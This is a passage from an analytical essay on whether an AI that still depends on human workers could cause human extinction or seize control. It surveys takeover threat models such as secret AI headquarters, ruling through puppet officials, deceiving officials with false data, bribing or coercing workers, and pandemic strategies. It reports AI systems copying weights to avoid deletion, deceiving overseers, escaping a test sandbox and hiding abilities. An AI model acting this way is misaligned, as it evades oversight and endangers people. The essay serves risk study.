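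An AI could first test whether it can maintain itself without people. Heninger thinks people would detect such tests much more easily than a hidden motive. We may have no reliable way to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but we could probably tell that it had begun making semiconductors or running its own electric grid. He notes that people might even ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes, and calls this request obviously dangerous.

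Lee makes a similar point about weapons in the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world might escape attention, but they could not produce the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. A chip factory would also be hard to hide, because it is among the largest and most conspicuous industrial buildings.

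Unlike a secret arsenal, however, a chip factory has a legitimate purpose, and people might be pleased to see an AI running one. Cotra expects that once AIs can handle every aspect of their own production, AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip them will race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In that case, the AI would have little need to hide its tests, because its owners would commission them, pay for them and publish the results.

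This is the best answer to the testing dilemma, but it only partly resolves it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is usually cheaper. Such a company learns how well its factory runs with few people, but it has no commercial reason to find out what would happen with no people anywhere, including at its suppliers, the power company and the mines. Cotra herself expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last few workers are. An AI would be uncertain too, so if it wanted to survive, it would have a reason to keep those workers alive.

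An AI might also take control first and do its testing afterwards. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to a sceptical study by the think tank RAND that, once we have lost control, the AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans. This avoids the dilemma because extinction would come last. People would still be alive while the AI built and tested its industry, so the reply is consistent with Heninger's point about sudden death.

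### Coercion, indifference and planning ahead

An AI could also survive by forcing or persuading skilled people to keep working until it has learnt what they know. Heninger accepts that this is possible, but thinks it much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the necessary people live all over the world and have different outlooks. His point is strong today if Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people are needed is about right, but it will weaken as automation reduces that number. Cotra adds that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building some of the infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret.

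dnhkng makes a stronger claim, that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate. History suggests otherwise. In the 1930s and 1940s the Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers design aircraft, and some of those aircraft went into service. Forced experts can certainly hold things back, and one saboteur in a chip factory could do a lot of damage. But the difficulty of coercing experts is a matter of cost and risk, and doesn't make it impossible. In any case, an AI that coerces its maintenance workers has to keep them alive.

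The AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger replies that his argument is about AIs with long-term goals, because the usual case for expecting an AI to kill everyone also depends on such goals. That case relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason both to preserve itself and to seize everything. This is a fair reply to the usual case, though Heninger grants that some humans commit murder-suicide.

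One reader complained more generally that the AI Impacts post makes no effort to "think from the AI's perspective". The reader agreed that an AI would need a habitable Earth for more than zero days, and thought the number of days was an interesting question. But the reader believed that somebody who imagined being the AI, and really wanted to solve the problem, would have noticed obvious partial remedies that the post overlooks.

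The complaint seems fair. An AI that planned ahead could buy spare chips while people were still making them. The fleet of a million chips described above would need about 1.7 million replacements over ten years, assuming that chips do not age in storage. The AI could also choose older, simpler hardware, and install solar panels and batteries beside its data centres so that a failure elsewhere on the grid would not shut them down. Each step would look like a sensible business decision. Together they might extend the AI's survival from a few weeks to a decade or more, but they would only delay its failure.

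The argument also assumes that waiting is safe for the AI. An AI may expect its owners to shut it down or build a rival. If it put the chance of being shut down this year at 90%, a 37% chance of surviving alone would look better. Killing everyone would still be a poor choice, because the AI needs to stop particular people from switching it off but needs others to run the power stations. It would do better to leave some people alive, unless it thought that any survivors would be a greater danger to it than the loss of their labour.

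Another reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* thought that Heninger had misunderstood the scenario. The reader argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence, and would be too competent to make the obvious mistake of killing people it still needed. That may be true of the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, but a weaker system could become able to design a deadly pathogen long before it could run a chip industry.

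For these weaker systems, the argument nearly rules out sudden extinction by an AI that wants to survive and knows it is not yet self-sufficient. That protection ends once the AI can replace the workforce, and it covers only as many people as the AI needs.

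## Mass death caused by an AI that still depends on people

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but it can still have the means to kill them. Newfoundland's coastal towns lived on cod for centuries, yet fishing fleets caught so much of it that the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. The fleets were able to destroy the stock while they still depended on it. Dependence on people would likewise restrain an AI only if the AI recognized that dependence and gave it enough weight.

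A careful AI that wanted to survive would have reason to avoid most kinds of mass death, not just extinction, because pandemics and nuclear wars kill people regardless of their jobs. Suppose 50 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population, could keep its machines running, which would fit Cotra's guess of tens of millions. An event that killed 99% of people at random would leave more than 50 million alive, but it would also kill about 99% of the engineers in a chip factory, and the factory would stop.

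A machine can also cause a disaster by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, probably because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The system had no goals, no industry and no prospect of surviving a nuclear war, but it might have helped to start one if Petrov had believed the report.

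Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It adds that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems would have to become much better at long-term planning and evading oversight, among other things, before they could cause humanity to lose control. A much less capable AI might still cause an accident that kills a great many people.

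If an AI has only short-term goals and its task ends on Friday, a power cut next month wouldn't interfere with that task. The main worry with such an AI would be that it causes deaths as a side effect of the task. Dependence on people also wouldn't restrain an AI that put its aim above its own survival, or one that obeyed a human attacker. The attacker doesn't need the chip industry, since people lived without it until the middle of the last century.

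### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or the machine itself used that power. Many people dismiss the danger from AI because they find a rogue machine implausible, which Nielsen considers a mistake.

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped people develop semiconductors and much of modern biology, but also nuclear weapons. He then asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or kill more than 90% of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies are there to be discovered. Nielsen says nobody knows of one yet. But an ASI might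 quickly find one that people would have needed centuries to find, and it could supply the expertise most would-be attackers lack.

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts this will be enough, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training could make an openly available model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen had argued that governments have more hope of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than of AI, because a bomb needs scarce material and a lot of money. AI systems consist mostly of ideas, which spread easily, and the computing they need keeps getting cheaper.

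Few people want to end the world, but some have tried. Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987 and had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to start it. They expected their members to survive, though members of some other groups have intended to die with everyone else. One historian writes that the police found enough nerve agent in the cult's possession to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed dozens.

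The cult is evidence for both sides. It had money, laboratories and a wish to bring about mass death, and it did not share the restraint that an AI, or anyone else, might show. But it killed perhaps one person for every 100,000 that its stock could in theory have killed, so a group can have a weapon without being able to use it effectively. Nielsen worries that AI will supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

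Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that institutions adapt. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused the ozone hole, and they could likewise control laboratory equipment and watch for dangerous orders. His essay includes a recent example. Some scientists fear that "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules, could spread unchecked because immune systems would not recognise them. Many researchers whose work was leading towards such organisms have publicly abandoned it. Nielsen accepts that such responses will work well in the short term, but he expects a sudden jump in what one person can do and doubts that institutions will keep up.

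The argument seems right about what would follow if a recipe for ruin existed and an AI could find it. It gives much less reason to think that one exists, and Nielsen grants that the subject is still at the stage of toy models. But the argument is a strong reply to the industrial sceptic, because the AI in Nielsen's main example would not need its own factories. It supplies knowledge to a cult member, who could do the physical work with equipment that ordinary companies already make.

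### How much AI has helped novices in the laboratory

Nielsen has a future AI in mind, but researchers can measure what existing models add to a person's competence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they had to make was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The rest could also use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

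The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

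AI may still have helped with the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish it, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also provides little evidence about skilled attackers, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so even those who finished had not carried out a whole project.

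People with AI do much better when the work is on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So the novices got perhaps half of what the AI could offer, even on a test that involved no physical lab work.

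A lack of tacit knowledge, which Heninger thinks would also hold back an AI in a chip factory, is an obvious explanation for the gap between screen and laboratory, but it may not be the only one. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This matters because companies can correct a model's errors much faster than novices can gain experience. But the paper reanalyses an old trial, and nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

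Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent such misuse, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their view deserves some weight. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of each group grew cells, though very few people completed all three core tasks. Overall, the evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help and that newer ones probably give more. It doesn't show how likely an attack is, and it has almost no bearing on whether an attack could kill everyone.

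### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The most direct study of that question is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

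Nuclear war came out as the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too widely scattered, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, made a similar point on a panel that The Debrief covered, but added that a country could apparently build an arsenal large enough to cause extinction if it really wanted to.

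An AI could still help start an ordinary nuclear war, which would itself be a catastrophe. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's report at length, lists three ways this might happen. A government might give an AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive officials with false messages or sensor data, or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. People built the weapons and maintain them, so the AI would not need its own industry in any of these cases.

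RAND took disease more seriously. Vermeer says a combination of pathogens could probably reach a lethality of nearly 100%, but that the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. By his figures, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

A disease that infected everyone and killed half of them would kill about 4 billion people, but this would still be far from extinction. To leave only 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill 99.99994% of the population. If just 1% of people avoided infection, about 82 million would survive however lethal the disease was. The report reaches no conclusion on whether disease is a likely extinction risk, but does not rule it out.

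In the third case, an AI arranges for factories to make greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the team's hypothesis, although the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

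This case does require an enormous industry, but the existing human one could be enough if the people running it did not know what the gases were for. Keeping them ignorant would be very hard. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret stockpile of 300 million tonnes would release the same amount if one part in 23,000 leaked each year.

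The report also considers combinations of catastrophes. For example, a pandemic would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. And a small, impoverished population might not survive the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods, and that the team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should offer a counterexample. Both seem to have a point, because a study of three methods cannot rule out a fourth, but the possibility of a method nobody can describe is weak evidence of danger.

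The evidence that an AI could help cause a catastrophe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could cause extinction. The warheads already exist, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which nobody designed, killed tens of millions of people. The case for extinction rests only on scenarios, each with a step that nobody knows how to complete. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on possible causes, describes extinction as seemingly unlikely but impossible to rule out, which seems to fit RAND's findings too.

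### Whether the AI would have to outlast its victims

Vermeer thinks an AI could exterminate humanity only if it had all four of these things: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

The last requirement resembles the industrial sceptic's argument, but RAND gives a different reason for it. The AI has to keep running after society collapses so that it can find and kill the survivors. In the disease scenario, RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI could not then pursue the survivors, which is a good reason to doubt that a present-day AI could kill everyone.

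It is a much lower bar than Cotra's self-sufficiency, however. An AI that had to work for another three years would not need to make any chips. In the earlier example of a million chips with no replacements, about 607,000 would still be working by then. The AI would need power, and robots or loyal humans to act for it, but it could use up its stocks without replacing them. It would stop working soon after everyone had died.

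The greenhouse gases might not require even that. They would stay in the air and keep heating the planet for hundreds or thousands of years, even after the last computer had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario does not include survival without maintainers, although the report's general list does. A population that survived the attack but was too weak to withstand a later disaster could also die out after the computers had stopped.

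These courses make sense only for an AI that does not need to survive, or for an attacker who does not need the AI to survive. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, so an error could well cause a catastrophe but is much less likely to cause extinction. But he also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

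## Taking control while people still do the physical work

In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a British trading firm, governed much of India. Its armies had several times as many Indian soldiers as British ones, and Indian farmers, clerks and labourers did nearly all the work. The Company ruled these people even though it could not have replaced them. An AI might gain power in a similar way, by directing the people who still run the mines and power stations.

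An AI wouldn't need robots to take over this way, but it would need ways to act through people, such as money, persuasion, threats or the authority of a government. It would also have to stop people from taking power back, since control that they can still reverse doesn't count as a takeover.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were very many of them and they worked together against us. Other writers had argued that a superintelligent AI could invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate people at will. Karnofsky compares the human-level AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation over the internet. He leaves aside why AIs would do this.

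His count of copies draws on a report by Cotra that estimates how much computing an AI would need to do a person's intellectual work. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is several hundred million copies. By Karnofsky's comparisons, this would be more than 100 times the strength of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

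The number assumes that the AI arrives in about 2036 and can do anything that a person working remotely can do. Karnofsky also assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that figure to the central estimate would cut the count to about 30 million, though he says that the report's central assumptions taken together would raise it, since they imply a later and larger training run. The owner's computers must also be able to do 10³⁰ operations in a year. If training had taken them three years, they could run only about 100 million copies at a time.

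Even 30 million skilled workers who never slept would be formidable. But copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, so they would be less useful than as many independent experts. They also couldn't do physical work directly. Karnofsky argues that they could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. That is reasonable, but much of their power would then depend on people continuing to help.

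People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and thinks they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could rent it in their own names so the authorities would see nothing unusual. The AIs might instead stay on a company's servers and produce false evidence that they were earning it money. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

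He thinks keeping the number of AIs low would not necessarily prevent this. If most of the world's computers were doing something else, a single AI could break into a few of them, find some human allies and earn money to rent more computers.

A headquarters for the full population would be hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so it could run at most ten of Karnofsky's copies. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million of these chips and about 21 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large power stations. Chips will probably be more efficient by 2036, but even a tenfold improvement would leave a conspicuous demand of about 2 gigawatts. A million copies would be easier to conceal. Even with the old chips, they would need only about 70 megawatts and would look like one more large data centre, though they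 would still need someone to maintain the power lines.

### From adviser to ruler

The AI might not have to hide a headquarters if it could influence the people already in charge. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, takes its title from Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In the essay's scenario, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't fully understand. The company follows the advice because it is good, and keeps the adviser secret to protect its lead. The AI then secretly gains control of the systems at rival companies, or strikes a deal with them.

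Later, the AI encourages companies and governments to use robots throughout the economy. People agree because robots are profitable, or because they fear losing a war that the AI has helped to start. The essay calls automating the economy "the hard part", harder than killing people afterwards. During this period, people would do most of the physical work while the AI made more and more of the decisions.

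One commenter objected that the AI in this story still needs robot factories, killer drones and laboratories that can make viruses, so it could never carry out the massacre if people kept control of such equipment or other AIs defended them. This is a good objection to the massacre scenario, and keeping control of the equipment is a sensible policy. That policy offers less protection against a loss of control, because governments and companies exercise most of their power through orders, contracts and payments. An AI that drafts a ministry's decisions may never need a weapon. But officials can ignore a draft, so this influence would be easy to reverse at first.

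Another LessWrong post sets out how an AI might take over a government. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, apparently by Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, imagines a world in which neither superintelligence nor molecular nanotechnology is possible. An AI could still kill everyone in three steps:

1. It takes power in one country, with the help of people there.
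2. It builds a large robotic industry in that country.
3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

For the first step, the AI might advise a candidate who wins an election, run an electronic system of government or arrange a coup. Turchin doubts that anyone would simply put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the forces that look after them are cautious and worry about hacking. An AI that controlled the government would get the weapons anyway. Since nobody would welcome an AI ruler, it would govern secretly through human puppets. Turchin thinks the whole world would be harder to capture this way, because countries have different systems of government. The AI might use a secret adviser in North Korea and an elected puppet in the United States, but it would have to get both into place at about the same time.

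Turchin acknowledges that the second step would be dangerous for the AI. Its country would be most vulnerable to attack from outside while the robots were under construction. To survive the war that follows, the new industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and hiding it "could be difficult" even if much of it were underground. The delay would also give rival AIs time to take over other countries.

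He suggests that this step might take around a year, with chip factories as the main obstacle. That looks far too short, because by dnhkng's figures a single advanced chip factory takes three to five years to build, and this one would have to do without foreign suppliers. During that time, the AI would depend on its human workers and on its neighbours not realising what it was doing.

The first step is much easier to believe than the second, because people have done similar things many times. An AI that could persuade and plan as well as a good political adviser might be able to help someone do it again. But this would only take over one country, and people elsewhere could still respond. Turchin notes that an AI could become the world's sole ruling power without robots or killing, "just by enslaving" people. But he doesn't explain how the AI would get from controlling one country to ruling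 the world while its workforce was still human.

### A story in which the AI needs the survivors

People play a larger part in a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an AI called Sable built by a fictional company, Galvanic. AI in Context, which made a video version, quotes many of the details in its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems. If each step of its reasoning equaled one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because that would attract attention.

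Copies of Sable then escape from the company's control and gather money, computers and human helpers. Sable could kill nearly everyone at this point, but its data centres would stop without people to maintain them, so it secretly starts a pandemic that leaves most people alive and frightened. They give Sable enormous amounts of computing to look for cures, and they use AI and robots to replace the workers who have fallen ill. The disease returns in several waves, so people go on needing help. Humanity dies out only after Sable's machines can manage without people.

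The story meets Heninger's objection, because the survivors build their own replacements before they die. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration, not a forecast, so its details don't all have to be likely. But the pandemic seems a risky tool for an AI that depends on people. It would have to do enough harm to make governments desperate, without killing so many engineers that chip production stopped. The AI would also have to be confident that frightened governments would use more AI rather than shut it down.

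AI in Context simplified the story and made Sable more like today's systems. In the book, Sable becomes more capable as it runs on more machines and thinks as a single mind across all of them, while in the video it runs as many separate copies. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario, so the story doesn't depend on a breakthrough in design. It may not depend on the pandemic either, because companies already have commercial reasons to automate.

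*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the book's website, suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". That could be true of the people who knowingly help it with some decisive step, but far more people would keep its computers running, most of them without knowing that they were helping an AI do anything unusual.

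### How many people an AI needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants to track that number over time. An AI that needs a million people has to keep a large part of society working. If it needs only a few thousand or a few hundred, she thinks coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, which would make a takeover much easier.

Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers. The workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks a society run this way would be possible in principle at least a decade before robots could do every job cheaply, but he expects it would need tens of millions of people. Cotra says she has in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand humans doing the awkward tasks that remain.

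Lee still disagrees, because the awkward tasks are spread all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles or squeeze into crawl spaces to connect cables. He isn't sure whether the AI would need millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he is confident that thousands would not be enough.

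Lee seems to be right about an AI that wants to keep something like the present world economy going. An AI willing to operate on a smaller scale could manage with fewer people for a time. So the number of people an AI needs depends on how many copies of itself it wants to run, how long it wants to run them, and how good its robots are.

An AI would be a greater threat if it needed only thousands of workers, because it could more easily afford to buy their loyalty. By a rough calculation, if it paid each worker an extra $100,000 a year, a thousand workers would cost $100 million, which a successful company could afford. Thirty million would cost $3 trillion, close to the annual output of France.

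Secrets are also easier to keep in small groups. If each person who knows about a plan has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 90% with ten people, 37% with a hundred and about 0.004% with a thousand. Even a workforce of a thousand would therefore be too large to keep a conspiracy secret, unless most of its members didn't know whom they were really working for.

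In practice most of them might not need to know, and they would already be getting a wage. Some people don't seem to mind an AI employer. A website called rentahuman.ai opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for errands such as collecting a package. More than 400,000 people signed up, according to *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* (Whatcott, 2026), a post on a company blog. However, some observers dismissed the site as marketing, and people who sign up don't necessarily do any jobs. Collecting a package is also much simpler than repairing a transformer.

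A sceptical LessWrong post, *one does not simply replace the humans*, argues that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from keeping people around, because replacing their industry would take a long time. But if people are so useful, an AI also has more reason to control them.

### What AI systems have done so far

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They rated the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

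Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of digital replication, with conflicting results, so they called the evidence "speculative". Later experiments are more impressive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade, reports that AI agents broke into other computers and launched working copies of a model on them. It adds that a rogue frontier system would first have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and might need much more hardware.

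Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a report by a Romanian news channel, explains that the GPT and Claude models in these tests installed a different model, Qwen, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are not public. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts, and in one run it spread through computers in four countries in under three hours after a single instruction.

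The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought the result was probably a first for an AI model but compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected a company with even moderate monitoring to notice something as large as a leading model moving through its network.

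Small models would be harder to spot. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be only months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The openly available GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole copying process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

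Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. A virus that can choose its own next move could be more troublesome than an ordinary one. But a model small enough to run on household devices would probably be poor at strategy, and running on a million televisions would not give it control of a government. Replication could make an AI hard to remove, but that is only one part of a takeover.

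The evidence on persuasion is also limited. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly plausible" that AI systems have the relevant ability, and say the support comes from few studies, narrow experiments or both. An experiment can measure whether an AI changes somebody's opinion in a conversation, but an AI that ruled through puppet officials would have to keep them loyal for years while rivals, journalists and other AIs tried to win them over. Nobody has tested that, and it would be difficult to test responsibly.

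Several reports describe AI agents acting without permission. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting loss of control, cites research in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion, and deceived their overseers when they believed nobody was watching. According to Futurism, Anthropic says that a preview version of its Claude Mythos model escaped a restricted test environment, gained access to the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Futurism is suspicious of the company's motives for publicising this. The cases Axios has reported are further evidence that the problem exists outside thought experiments.

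These actions show that an AI doesn't always stay within the limits people set. They are still a long way from a takeover, which would require an AI to keep money, computers and authority after people had discovered what it was doing. No AI is publicly known to have done this. The available evidence also doesn't show how soon one might, because AI systems are improving faster than researchers can study them carefully and publish the results.

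### Whether the workers could refuse

If an AI depends on human labour, it seems that workers could stop it by refusing to work. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers responded with a general strike that stopped trains and cut off gas, water and electricity in the capital, while many civil servants refused to follow orders. Kapp gave up within a week. An AI should be even more vulnerable to a strike because, as Turchin points out, it needs electricity constantly and people do not. Lee hopes that workers with cameras and earpieces wouldn't tolerate taking orders from an AI.

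However, people can use their veto only if they notice the takeover. The Berlin workers knew that a coup had taken place, but employees of a power company may never find out that an AI has captured the government if the same ministers stay in office and wages arrive on time. Stuxnet did so much damage partly because the technicians trusted their instruments.

People might well notice an AI trying to take control. *Signals in the Noise* suggests an AI's early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, although a more capable system could learn to hide them. Cotra thinks a current model attempting a takeover would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Karnofsky also expects some warnings, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and that people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance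 of success.

Workers would then have to act together. When Indian soldiers rebelled against the East India Company in 1857, most of the rebels came from one of its three armies. The other two stayed largely loyal, and the British won. An AI could try to divide its workers in the same way, by paying some of them very well and threatening others. It could also prepare for a strike. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, the government and the power industry had built up large stocks of coal. The power stayed on for almost a year, and the miners went back to work without an agreement.

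Cutting the power would hurt people as well as the AI, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid. Technicians could do less harm by switching off particular data centres, and this would probably be enough to stop an AI that was confined to a few of them. If it had spread to hundreds, the technicians would have to find every one, and some would also be supporting banks and emergency services. People would accept the disruption if they thought the alternative was extinction, but they might not if the AI seemed to be governing tolerably well.

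People's ability to refuse to work for an AI is therefore a real but unreliable check on its power. Dictators have held power for decades while depending completely on the people they ruled, so dependence on labour doesn't prevent lasting control. But a human dictator has police and soldiers who can make workers obey, and an AI without robots would have to persuade people to fill those roles too. If those people changed sides, the AI would have no other means of force.

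The balance of power between the AI and the workers would change as machines took over more of the work. If a power station needed 20 people where it now needs 200, each worker would have more power to shut it down, but the AI could bribe, watch or replace them more easily. Once robots could do all 20 jobs, a strike would no longer shut the station down.

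## From directed workers to factories that build factories

Before robots could do every job in a power station, people would have to build the first of them. An AI could therefore become self-sufficient gradually, by directing human workers while they build the machines that will replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this process into three stages, in which AI systems first direct human labourers, then run factories where robots do all the work, and finally build things with very small machines (nanotechnology).

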